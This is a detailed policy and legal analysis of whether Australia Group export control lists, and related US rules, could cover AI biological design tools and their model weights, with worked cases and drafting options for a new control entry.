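# Extending Australia Group biological export controls to AI biological design tools

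## The Australia Group and its biological control lists

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of 42 states and the European Union whose members license exports of goods and know-how useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Analysts have proposed that the Group extend its lists to biological design tools, which are AI models that researchers use to design proteins and DNA sequences. Critics doubt that licences could limit the spread of these tools, because many are free to download and laboratories outside the Group also build them. They also worry that controls could harm open science.

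### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that predicts or generates biological molecules or genomes. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, takes the sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA and the chemical structures of small molecules, and predicts the three-dimensional shape they form together. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates a protein backbone to meet a user's requirement, such as binding to a particular site on a target protein. A companion model then supplies an amino-acid sequence for that backbone. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, predicts which bases come next in a DNA sequence. It can therefore estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or generate new sequences as long as a small bacterial genome.

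Biologists use AI biological design tools to look for drugs, enzymes and vaccines. Those proposing export controls worry that the same tools could help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen.

How a developer releases a model affects what foreign users receive. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and adapt the model. RFdiffusion and Evo 2 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights. With hosted access, people use a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's computers. Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold 3 to most users this way and gives the weights only to academic researchers who apply for them. Sending weights to another country is an intangible transfer, an export with no physical shipment. A foreign user with hosted access receives only the model's output.

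### An informal group with national licences

The Australia Group grew out of the Iran–Iraq war. According to the Group's *History*, a United Nations team found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but their rules differed and buyers were soon trying to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. In the early 1990s, evidence emerged that dual-use materials (those with both civilian and military uses) had gone to biological weapons programmes, and members agreed controls on specific biological agents. They later added controls on equipment, technology and software.

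The Australia Group has gained only two members since 2007, Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), a paper for a European network of think tanks. Since 2014, a state outside the Group has been able to become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the Group's guidelines and lists. Members neither approve nor verify these declarations. Kazakhstan made one in 2015, and the Chair welcomed two more, from Albania and Montenegro, in the plenary statement (Australia Group, 2026).

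China and Russia are neither members nor adherents, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, points out. Russia's absence has probably helped the Group to function. Russia belongs to the other multilateral export control regimes, which Brockmann describes as increasingly bogged down since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. China's absence is the bigger problem for any control on AI. China has introduced three UN General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which developing states have used to criticise export control regimes with self-selected members. Many countries outside the Group still copy its lists into their own law.

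The Australia Group is not based on a treaty. According to its *Introduction*, participants take on no legally binding obligations, and the arrangement depends on shared commitment and the strength of each country's own measures. Members share a set of lists and the *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). Each government writes the lists into national law and makes its own licensing decisions, and the guidelines leave every transfer to its "sole and sovereign judgment".

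Exporters must apply for a licence to export a listed item, but listing does not ban the export. Officials consider the buyer, the intended use, any middlemen and the quality of the recipient country's own controls. The government should refuse the licence if it judges that the item is meant for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion.

The lists take effect only through national law, so an item can be controlled in one member state and not yet in another. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), a guide for licensing and customs officers dated January of that year, already had an entry for the toxin neosaxitoxin. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, added the toxin to US regulations that December through its *Implementation of Certain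 Australia Group Decisions* (2024). Britain has been slower to adopt the Group's 2025 changes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), published in October, gave early December 2026 as the expected date for putting them into UK law, subject to approval by ministers and Parliament.

The guidelines also include a catch-all control, which can require a licence for items on no list. An exporter needs authorisation once its government has informed it that an unlisted item may be for use in chemical or biological weapons activities. If the exporter learns of such a purpose itself, it must notify the authorities, which decide whether to require a licence. Because the rule covers unlisted items in general, it can in principle apply to an AI model today. However, it works best when the customer is identifiable, and a developer who posts model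 weights for anyone to download may never learn who has downloaded them.

Catch-all controls also commit members to less coordination than listings do. Under the Group's no-undercut policy, once one member has refused a licence, another will license an essentially identical export only after consulting the first. The policy does not apply to refusals under catch-all provisions, which members are only encouraged to tell each other about. If one government used a catch-all to stop a company from sending a design tool to a suspect laboratory, a second member could let a company in its own territory supply the same tool without consulting the first.

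Listing design tools would bring them under the no-undercut policy, but the wording would need attention because the guidelines have no test for whether two pieces of software are "essentially identical". They define the term by reference to the same agent or chemical, or equipment of similar specification going to the same consignee. On those terms, it would be hard to compare a model with a version that a user has trained further.

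### What the biological lists cover

The Australia Group publishes five common control lists of items that members agree to license for export. Two concern chemical weapons. The other three cover human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and dual-use biological equipment with its related technology and software.

The Australia Group's equipment list, the *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), took its present form on 1 October 2025 and has 11 entries. Most describe a machine and set a size or technical feature that brings it under control. Fermenters, for example, are controlled at 20 litres or more, so a customs officer can tell from a specification sheet whether one is covered. Only the entry on nucleic acid synthesizers, which make DNA or RNA strands to a specified sequence, has a software clause.

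The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (27 March 2026) identifies the agents it covers by name. It contains 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and two fungi, including the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Members both add and remove entries, and in March 2026 they removed virus number 27, which the 2024 handbook lists as lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus.

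Controls on a listed agent cover isolated live cultures, extracted or isolated toxin preparations, and material deliberately inoculated or contaminated with the agent. Licensed vaccines and vaccines in authorised trials are exempt. The controls apply whether the agent is natural, enhanced, modified or synthesized from scratch, so a listed virus that a laboratory builds from synthetic DNA is also controlled.

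Below the named agents comes the entry most relevant to design tools. It covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms. A genetic element is physical nucleic acid, such as a plasmid or genome, and it falls under control when it codes for any of the following (a modified organism does so when it contains any of them):

- (a) any gene specific to a listed virus, or any product translated from such a gene;
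- (b) any gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus, if that gene is a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health, in itself or through its products, or if it "could endow or enhance pathogenicity";
- (c) any listed toxin, or a sub-unit of one.

Clause (a) is the strictest because it covers any gene specific to a listed virus, even one unrelated to disease. Clause (b) adds a test of harm because a bacterium has thousands of genes, most of which play no part in causing illness. Clause (c) depends on what the nucleic acid codes for, regardless of which organism contains it.

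According to a technical note, a sequence endows or enhances pathogenicity under clause (b) when inserting it into a recipient organism is likely to make that organism usable, or more usable, for deliberately causing disease or death. The note's examples of changes that might count include greater virulence or transmissibility, a wider host range, resistance to medical treatment and the ability to evade the immune system.

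This test is the closest the list comes to controlling a biological function rather than a named organism, and people who worry about design tools are mostly concerned with function. But the test applies only within clause (b), so a gene must be specific to a listed bacterium or fungus before what it could do matters. A new model-generated sequence that no listed organism carries may therefore match no part of the entry, even if it would make some unlisted microbe more dangerous.

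Closer variants are harder to classify. The technical notes set no similarity threshold for "specific to", and they do not define how far a redesigned protein can differ from a listed toxin before it no longer counts as that toxin. The words "enhanced" and "modified" in the general rule on pathogens and toxins suggest that small changes do not remove an agent from the list. But the text gives a licensing officer little basis for deciding whether the controls cover a protein that does the same harm with a largely new sequence.

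The technical note on genetic elements lists chromosomes, genomes, plasmids, transposons, vectors and inactivated organisms from which someone could recover nucleic acid, and it includes material that chemists have synthesized in whole or in part. The examples are not exhaustive, but all of them are physical materials. On the natural reading, neither a DNA sequence in a computer file nor the model that produced it is a genetic element.

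A sequence file might still be controlled as "technology". The equipment list also covers technology directly associated with listed pathogens and toxins. Technology here means specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and sending it abroad electronically counts as an export. Whether the sequence of a listed virus meets that definition is debatable. The question will often make no practical difference, because the control exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain, and public databases hold the genomes of many listed agents. The technology control would not cover a novel sequence unconnected to any listed agent.

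### How an item reaches a list

Members could close some of these gaps by adding an entry, and the procedure is fairly simple. In Brockmann's account, national specialists discuss new science in a standing body called the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. Proposals to change the lists go to the Implementation Meeting, where licensing and policy officials decide by consensus, usually with no further approval from the annual plenary. The Group normally holds one more round of meetings between plenaries. It can also adopt a change by silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if no member objects before a deadline.

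Members agreed to the software clause at a virtual Implementation Meeting in May 2021 and later adopted it by silence procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021) rule added it to US regulations that October, about five months after the meeting, which is quick for international export control. The decision also shows that members can agree on software when they want to, though in this case they were extending an existing entry for a machine.

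In weighing a proposal, members use four factors that the Australia Group publishes:

1. whether any actor has used, developed, produced, transferred, sought or acquired the item for chemical or biological weapons purposes;
2. whether the item has significant potential for any actor to do any of those things with it for such purposes;
3. whether controlling the item would hinder the proliferation, development, production or use of these weapons, or could reasonably be expected to;
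4. whether the control would be reasonably practical to implement and enforce, in economic and administrative terms.

The factors are a framework for discussion, and members may consider others. A case for listing design tools need not rest on past misuse, because under the second factor the potential for misuse is enough to raise an item for discussion. The third and fourth factors are harder for the proposal to satisfy, since a licence requirement does not hinder anyone who can get the same file elsewhere. An accompanying note explains "items" as chemicals, biological agents, and equipment with its "related technology and software". A design tool that runs on ordinary computers and has no tie to a listed machine does not fit well into any of these categories, so listing one would probably require a new kind of entry.

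Brockmann gives some reasons why members hesitate to list emerging technologies in general. A list entry needs stable technical parameters, and those are still changing in a young field. Governments may also want to protect scientific cooperation and avoid losing business, and they may disagree about how large the risk is. Many therefore prefer to talk to the companies and laboratories concerned and to use catch-all controls only if needed.

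The Group also has its own milder instrument. Its equipment list ends with items that experts propose for awareness-raising guidelines to industry, such as fermenters below the 20-litre threshold, and its pathogen list has a similar warning list. The Group could add design tools to such a section without requiring exporters to get a licence.

### Artificial intelligence on the agenda

The Group has said little publicly about AI. The Chair's statement from the Australia Group (2024) plenary in Paris lists AI among the subjects participants discussed, along with DNA synthesis, automation and advances in synthetic chemistry. At the same meeting, members revised the four factors, partly so that the lists could adapt to emerging technologies. A year later, in Sydney, the Australia Group (2025) plenary discussed "emerging technology including artificial intelligence" and noted its benefits and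 risks. In a joint statement that month, the Group called itself "agile and responsive" to changes in dual-use technology. The June 2026 plenary in Paris repeated the 2025 plenary's sentence on AI almost word for word.

None of the three statements announced an AI entry, although members updated the lists each year. The discussions are confidential, so a member may have made a proposal that failed or is still under discussion. As of early December 2026, no newer version of either biological list and no decision on AI was publicly known. The next opportunities for a decision are an intersessional meeting in Bratislava and the plenary in Paris in mid-2027.

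## What the existing software control covers and which AI tools it misses

The Australia Group has no entry for AI, so its equipment list covers a biological design tool only if the tool fits item 10, the entry on nucleic acid synthesizers, or counts as technology tied to something else the Group controls. Item 10 covers software made for certain DNA synthesis machines. Most design tools run on ordinary computers, so on the most natural reading, item 10 does not cover them.

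### The wording of item 10

Item 10 has a hardware part and a software part. In the Australia Group's version dated 1 October 2025, the hardware part covers synthesizers, alone or combined with an assembler (a device that joins short strands into longer ones). The machines must be at least partly automated and designed to produce unbroken strands longer than 500 bases (0.5 kilobases).

The threshold was three times as high in the Australia Group list of 30 November 2022, which covered machines designed to make strands over 1.5 kilobases "with error rates less than 5% in a single run". The 2025 text omits the error rate, so the entry now also covers machines that make long strands with higher error rates. The Group's web page for the list has continued to show the 2022 wording, and an exporter who consults it instead of the dated document could apply the wrong threshold.

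The software part covers a program only if it is both "designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers, controlled above" and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

The first condition is about what the developer made the software for. The words "controlled above" also tie it to the hardware threshold, so when members cut that threshold to 0.5 kilobases, they widened the software control without changing its wording.

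The second condition concerns what the software can do. It does not require any link to a listed pathogen or toxin, so software that can build a harmless gene meets it as readily as software that can build a dangerous one. The clause therefore covers a broad range of biology but only a narrow range of machines. The list does not define "functional", and "designing" could mean composing a new sequence or only planning how to make one that the user supplies. "Building" is clearer, since software can build DNA only by directing a machine.

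The clause does not exclude AI. If a manufacturer put a generative model into the software that runs its synthesizer, the combined program could meet both conditions.

### How the software clause came about

The controls covered machines before software. According to a US rule reprinted by vLex, the United States added certain assemblers and synthesizers to its own control list to reflect what Australia Group members had recommended in February 2017. The software clause, which began as an American proposal, followed four years later.

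Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on a range of technologies in November 2018, it received 36 on biotechnology, none of which dealt specifically with synthesizer software.

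BIS proposed a control anyway, in November 2020. It reasoned that someone could use the software to run a synthesizer and make a pathogen or toxin without obtaining any controlled organism or genetic element. The Australia Group had no such control then, so the American one would have been unilateral. But section 1758 also requires the Secretary of State to propose newly identified technologies to the relevant international regimes. The Group's members decided in May 2021 to adopt the clause, and the decision became final on 6 August, according to BIS's *Commerce Identifies Emerging Technology, Expands Controls on Exports of Software* (2021).

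This history supports a narrow reading of the clause. The 2020 proposal described software "for the operation of" synthesizers, while the Group's text uses "designed for". Both phrases fit a program that works with a synthesizer much better than they fit a model that generates protein designs on a laptop.

The final US rule (Federal Register, 2021) took effect on 5 October. It added an entry to the US control list, identified by the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 2D352. The entry uses the Group's two conditions and refers to 2B352.j, the US entry for the machines. BIS also extended an existing entry, 2E001, to technology for developing the software.

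Four respondents had commented on the proposal. One objected to the words "capable of", because an exporter might not know that a product could do something its developer never intended. BIS kept the words, replying that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". The objection would be stronger for AI models, which often turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. In item 10, the words "designed for" limit the capability test by linking the software to a machine. A new entry without that link would need some other limit.

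Another comment was that section 1758 refers only to "technology", which US export law defines separately from software. BIS answered that "technology" in that section includes software and physical goods. On that reading, BIS could use section 1758 to control a design tool whether or not model weights count as software.

One respondent feared that the control would damage trade and research with allies. BIS replied that exports to countries in the Group would generally need no licence. *New Controls on Biotech Software May Restrict Exports, Trigger CFIUS Filings*, a law firm's guide to the rule by Duffy, Ostrau and Chalat, lists China, Singapore and Israel among the many destinations for which exporters do need one. According to the guide, a foreign investor may also have to notify the US government before taking a stake in a company with this software.

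A licence may be necessary even when nothing leaves the country, because US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed" export. BIS expected universities and biochemical firms to apply for licences to give foreign students, faculty and employees access, but it estimated that the rule would produce only 15 applications a year, with a total paperwork cost of $230. Few products combine this kind of software with this kind of machine. A licence requirement for design tools that thousands of researchers use would be a much larger undertaking.

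The United States had not adopted the 0.5-kilobase threshold as of August 2026. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still set the limit at 1.5 kilobases and kept the 5 per cent error rate, which appears in full in VUMC's *Items controlled under ECCN 1A004, 2B351, 2B352 & 2D352* (2025), a compliance sheet from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The December 2024 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) had carried over the Group's decisions only as far as the 2024 plenary. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, mentions no later rule carrying over the Group's decisions. Software for a machine between the two thresholds was therefore on the Group's list but outside ECCN 2D352.

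### Definitions and exemptions

How the list treats any other AI tool depends on a few definitions, which the Australia Group prints at the end of the document:

- Software is a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into one.
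- Technology, the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or of technical assistance, such as training and consulting.
- An export is "an actual shipment or transmission of AG-controlled items out of the country".
- Technology or software is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not remove it from the public domain.

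The Australia Group lists cover software only where an entry specifically includes it, and item 10 is the only such entry on the biological equipment list. They cover technology without a separate entry if it is "directly associated with" a listed pathogen, toxin or piece of equipment, as far as national law permits.

Public-domain software and technology are both exempt, but only software has a separate exemption for retail products. This exemption requires that the supplier sell the software from stock without restriction, online or otherwise, and that the user be able to install it without substantial further help.

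The exemption for basic scientific research applies only to technology, not software, so a university group that sends synthesizer software to a partner abroad cannot rely on it, however academic the project. The definition is also fairly strict, since the work must be aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not at "a specific practical aim or objective". Research on how proteins fold would probably qualify, but a project to design an enzyme for a factory probably would not.

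### Whether model weights fit the definitions

The list does not mention model weights, licences that restrict use, or hosted access. How it applies to them can only be inferred from its wording, and national authorities could reach different conclusions.

Weights on their own fit the definition of software poorly, because they are numbers that a separate program reads and uses to carry out the calculation. One could argue that weights work as instructions because they determine what the computer does, but a spreadsheet's data also affects its output, and few people would call that data a program. A package that combines weights with the code to run them is easier to classify, because at least the code is software.

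Weights might instead count as technology. The list's examples of technical data include "models", but the word appears alongside blueprints, plans and diagrams and almost certainly means engineering models. The harder test is whether the weights are specific information necessary to develop, produce or use some product. A general protein model is useful for many products but necessary for hardly any. A model trained solely to predict the properties of one listed virus would come closer, and an official might consider it directly associated with that virus.

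Model weights classed as software would be controlled only if they met item 10's two conditions. Classing them as technology would apply the broader test of direct association with any listed agent or machine. A general-purpose design tool meets neither test, so neither label would bring it under control. BIS wrote a separate control for certain AI model weights in January 2025, but Miller & Chevalier report that BIS announced the rule's rescission that May.

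Whether a model is in the public domain depends on whether its licence restricts "further dissemination", as the definition puts it. A model should therefore be exempt if its licence forbids commercial use but lets anyone pass the weights on, but not if the licence forbids redistribution. Developers could reply that they enforce such terms through copyright, and that copyright restrictions do not count. That argument is probably too broad. If every licence term were merely a copyright restriction, a company could give software to selected customers, ban them from sharing it, and still call it public.

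A middle case is a licence that allows redistribution only if the next user accepts the same conditions. This literally restricts dissemination, although anyone who accepts the terms can obtain the model. It is unclear from the text whether this kind of restriction counts.

AlphaFold 3 is an easier case because its weights go only to academics who apply, which keeps them out of the public domain. That does not make them controlled, because the public domain exemption matters only when an entry would otherwise apply. Item 10's conditions currently exclude most design tools, but the exemption would become important if members wrote an entry that covered them.

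### Five cases

The table applies the October 2025 text to five situations. The results are interpretations of that text, not rulings by a licensing authority, and they do not account for catch-all controls.

| Case | Result under the Group's list | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design software shipped with a machine that makes 0.8-kilobase strands | Not controlled before the 2025 change, controlled after it | "controlled above" |
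| (b) A protein design program sold separately | Not controlled | "designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers" |
| (c) An open-weight genome model | Not controlled | The same words as in (b), and "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" |
| (d) Unreleased weights emailed to a foreign colleague | Probably not controlled | "only apply where specifically indicated" and "directly associated with" |
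| (e) Hosted access for a foreign user | Probably not controlled | "shipment or transmission" |

In case (a), the machine is automated and the software can both design a genetic element and direct the machine to make it. At 0.8 kilobases, the machine fell below the old threshold but exceeds the new one, so its software has become a controlled item without any change to the program. An export licence for the machine also authorises the minimum technology the buyer needs to install and run it, but that provision does not mention software. The exporter should therefore make sure the licence also names the program.

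The software control does not cover the program in case (b), even if a customer later converts an amino-acid sequence from the program into DNA and makes it on a controlled synthesizer. The developer did not design the program for such machines, and the program cannot build anything itself. Coverage would be less certain if the vendor added a feature that sent finished designs straight to a particular controlled synthesizer. The vendor could then argue that the retail exemption applied, provided that anyone could buy the program and install it without help.

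A genome model such as Evo 2, in case (c), comes closer to item 10 because it generates DNA sequences directly. It still fails the first condition, and it only outputs sequences rather than building them. Even if members deleted the reference to synthesizers, the public-domain exemption would still cover weights that anyone may download and share. To control this model, members would have to change both the entry and the exemption.

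The email in case (d) is an export, since the file leaves the country, and the weights are not yet in the public domain. They are uncontrolled because no entry covers them. That could change if the laboratory had built the model around a listed pathogen, because the weights might then be technology directly associated with the pathogen, although the sender could invoke the exemption for basic scientific research. It could also change if the colleague needed the weights to develop software for a controlled synthesizer. Once the laboratory published the weights without restrictions, sending the same file would be exempt.

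With hosted access, case (e), only the output crosses a border, not the weights. The controls cover that output only if it is itself controlled technology, such as non-public information necessary for producing a listed toxin. An official might also ask whether the service amounts to technical assistance, which the list defines to include instruction and consulting. That definition seems to be written for human advisers, and it would apply only if the help were directly associated with a listed agent or machine. If the provider copied the weights to a server abroad to speed up service for foreign users, that would be a transmission, and the analysis would be the same as for the emailed file.

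## US measures and proposals to control AI design tools

Since January 2025 the US government has taken three measures related to biological design tools, all outside the Australia Group. None of them lists such a tool. The government has controlled laboratory machines whose data could be used to train these tools, written a control on the weights of very large AI models, and used export controls to cut off access to two general-purpose models.

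### Laboratory machines that produce training data

On 16 January 2025, BIS added two kinds of laboratory instrument to the US control list through an interim final rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025). A rule of this type takes effect first and the agency collects comments afterwards. The new entry, ECCN 3A069, covers:

- flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure several features of individual cells at once, if they have 26 or more detectors or channels or their makers specially designed them for spectral analysis;
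- liquid chromatography mass spectrometers specially designed for top-down proteomics, which is the study of whole proteins rather than fragments.

A companion entry, ECCN 3E069, covers technology for developing or producing these machines. Certain medical devices that US regulators have cleared for sale are exempt.

BIS's main concern was that the machines generate large, high-quality biological datasets, which "countries of concern" could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain–machine interfaces, new materials and "possibly biological weapons". BIS added in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), that some countries were already pursuing such a strategy, but it did not name them.

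The rule controls design tools only indirectly. Genome models such as Evo 2 learn from DNA sequences, which neither machine produces, and a country that cannot buy the machines can still download published data. The rule makes more sense as an attempt to slow the collection of new measurements of cells and proteins.

Exporters need no licence to ship the machines to a group of countries made up mostly of US allies, and licence exceptions cover many other destinations. BIS's default is to refuse applications for China, Macau and countries such as Iran and North Korea, and it judges the rest case by case. It expected about 1,170 more licences a year, compared with the 15 applications a year it had forecast for synthesizer software. It estimated about half an hour of paperwork for each, which leaves out most of the work of checking a customer.

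In March 2025, the US-China Business Council (USCBC 2025) asked BIS to suspend the rule indefinitely, arguing that the controls would push China to develop its own instruments. It also wanted licence exceptions for hospitals because the machines are mostly used for civilian work such as cancer research.

BIS may drop half of the rule, the controls on high-parameter flow cytometers. The Commerce Department's regulatory agenda, as summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in mid-2026, describes an end to those controls and new ones on some biotechnology equipment. The agenda still listed the final rule as forthcoming, although White House reviewers had approved a final version in December 2025, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). The approved title includes the word "software", which the January 2025 title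 did not. That could mean design software, but it more likely means programs that run the instruments.

### A control on the weights of the largest models

BIS released a much broader rule in the same week. It mainly covered advanced computer chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, a control on AI model weights. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub, developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations anywhere in the world. BIS would have presumed refusal, with an exception for the United States and 18 allied countries.

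The entry covered only closed models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight models, even if they exceeded the threshold. A developer would therefore have had to count operations and compare its model with the open-weight models others had released.

The biological models of the time were too small to qualify. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (each number the model learns) for every unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA bases:

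6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Evo 2's training compute was about a forty-fifth of the threshold, and the model would have been exempt anyway because its weights are open. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that its developer did not release openly, used roughly 10²⁴ operations. A general-purpose model that was good at biology could have met the threshold, but BIS would have controlled it because of its training compute rather than its biological capabilities.

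The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from the congressional watchdog dated 12 May 2026, found that the rule remained legally in effect and that the department had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of September 2026.

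### The order to Anthropic

The third measure was a letter, which needed no list entry. The Commerce Department sent it on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

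Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the letter reportedly followed warnings about hacking rather than biology, namely that researchers had found a way past the safeguards and could use the models to write working attack code. A second letter on 26 June let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day in a notice that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted.

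The order matters for design tools because it treated hosted access as an export. Lawfare calls it the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, however, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Congress would probably not need the bill if BIS already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority.

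Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's position weak. A "deemed" export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into a hosted model never sees its weights or code. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work out the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign national that program as a release.

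The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual model answer could be controlled technology if it is information necessary to develop a controlled item. The Anthropic letter identified no such item. A biological case could fit the theory better, since pathogens and toxins are already on the control list and a model's output might be necessary to produce one. But the government would then be controlling particular answers, and someone would have to recognise them.

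A similar letter could within a day stop a US company from offering a hosted design tool to foreigners, but it would not affect copies of open weights already on other people's computers.

More US rules may follow. In June 2026, BIS sent an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" to White House reviewers, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule relies on section 1758, the same authority BIS used for synthesizer software, but its public summary does not name the technologies. The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority over items its regulations already cover, but it would not list design tools.

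### What analysts have asked for

Outright requests for a new Australia Group entry are hard to find. The closest is *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an August 2025 article in The Strategist, the journal of an Australian think tank. It calls on members to prioritize the Group's existing discussions of AI but proposes no wording for a control list. Its firmer demands are for domestic measures, including mandatory rules for AI developers in Australia and a system for reporting incidents.

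*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had already argued that design tools would make it easier to create harmful agents unlike any known pathogen or toxin, so controls that rely on names or similar sequences would not be enough. If so, the present lists will become outdated and should change, but that does not settle whether to list the tools or to describe their dangerous products better.

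In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues argued that rules written for large language models would suit biological design tools poorly, because design tools take less computing to train and their makers often release them openly. Their proposed measures, such as risk assessment and managed access, were mainly for developers and national governments to carry out.

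*Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out of a dialogue run by INHR, a Geneva organisation, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It recommends that governments test highly capable models and consider "whether and how to limit open access" to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It does not mention export controls. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and other Chinese organisations endorsed it. An Australia Group entry could not have drawn on Chinese support in the same way, because China is not a member of the Group.

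The most detailed of these plans would control data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), by a team that includes researchers from RAND and Johns Hopkins, sorts pathogen data into five levels. The lowest level holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. An independent US board would write the rules, and approved scientists would work with the most sensitive data inside secure computing environments. The plan would apply only to newly created data. It would begin as national law, though the team thinks it can last only if other countries with major laboratories adopt similar rules.

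In *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items*, Brockmann and Héau (2025) suggest a different role for the Australia Group in AI. Members could use the group to compare their experience of using AI in their licensing offices, for instance to help classify items.

### Ways to draft an entry

Of the seven approaches in the table, the first five would need the Australia Group to adopt new wording or agree on an interpretation, the sixth could begin in national law, and the seventh already exists.

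| Approach | What it would cover | What it would cover needlessly | Who would have to measure what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the synthesizer link from item 10 | Software that can design genetic elements | Everyday gene-editing and cloning software | Developers: whether designs are "functional" |
| Training compute | Large models trained on biological sequences | Large models for crops, enzymes or medicine | Developers: operations and the share of biological data |
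| Training data on listed pathogens | Models that learned from those agents | Vaccine and diagnostic models | Developers: contents of the dataset; officials: whether the records are true |
| Tested capability | Models that reach a set score on dangerous tasks | Models that score well but give little practical help | Government or approved testers: performance |
| Weights as technology | Weights closely tied to a listed agent or machine | Specialist models for treating one disease | Officials: whether the weights are "necessary" |
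| Data | New datasets on dangerous traits | Some vaccine and outbreak research | Laboratories: the level of each dataset |
| Catch-all | Any model going to a suspect user | Little, if officials have good information | Exporters and intelligence agencies: who the user is |

Removing the link to synthesizers would work only if members also changed "designing and building" to "designing or building". The entry would then cover programs that biologists use every day to plan harmless DNA, but it might still not cover a tool that outputs only amino-acid sequences.

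A compute threshold is easier to apply because developers can count operations before release. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ operations. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶. The order did not require an export licence for these models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

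The largest Evo 2 model exceeds a threshold of 10²³ operations by a factor of about 22. The smaller version, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion bases, used 1.0 × 10²³ operations by the same rule of thumb, so whether it was covered would depend on how the developer counted. A control-list entry would also have to specify whether someone who adapts an existing model must count the original training run. If not, almost every adapted version would fall below the threshold.

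A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. Bloomfield and colleagues report that, as a result, the model did badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. The threshold would still cover Evo 2, but not a much smaller model trained on those viruses.

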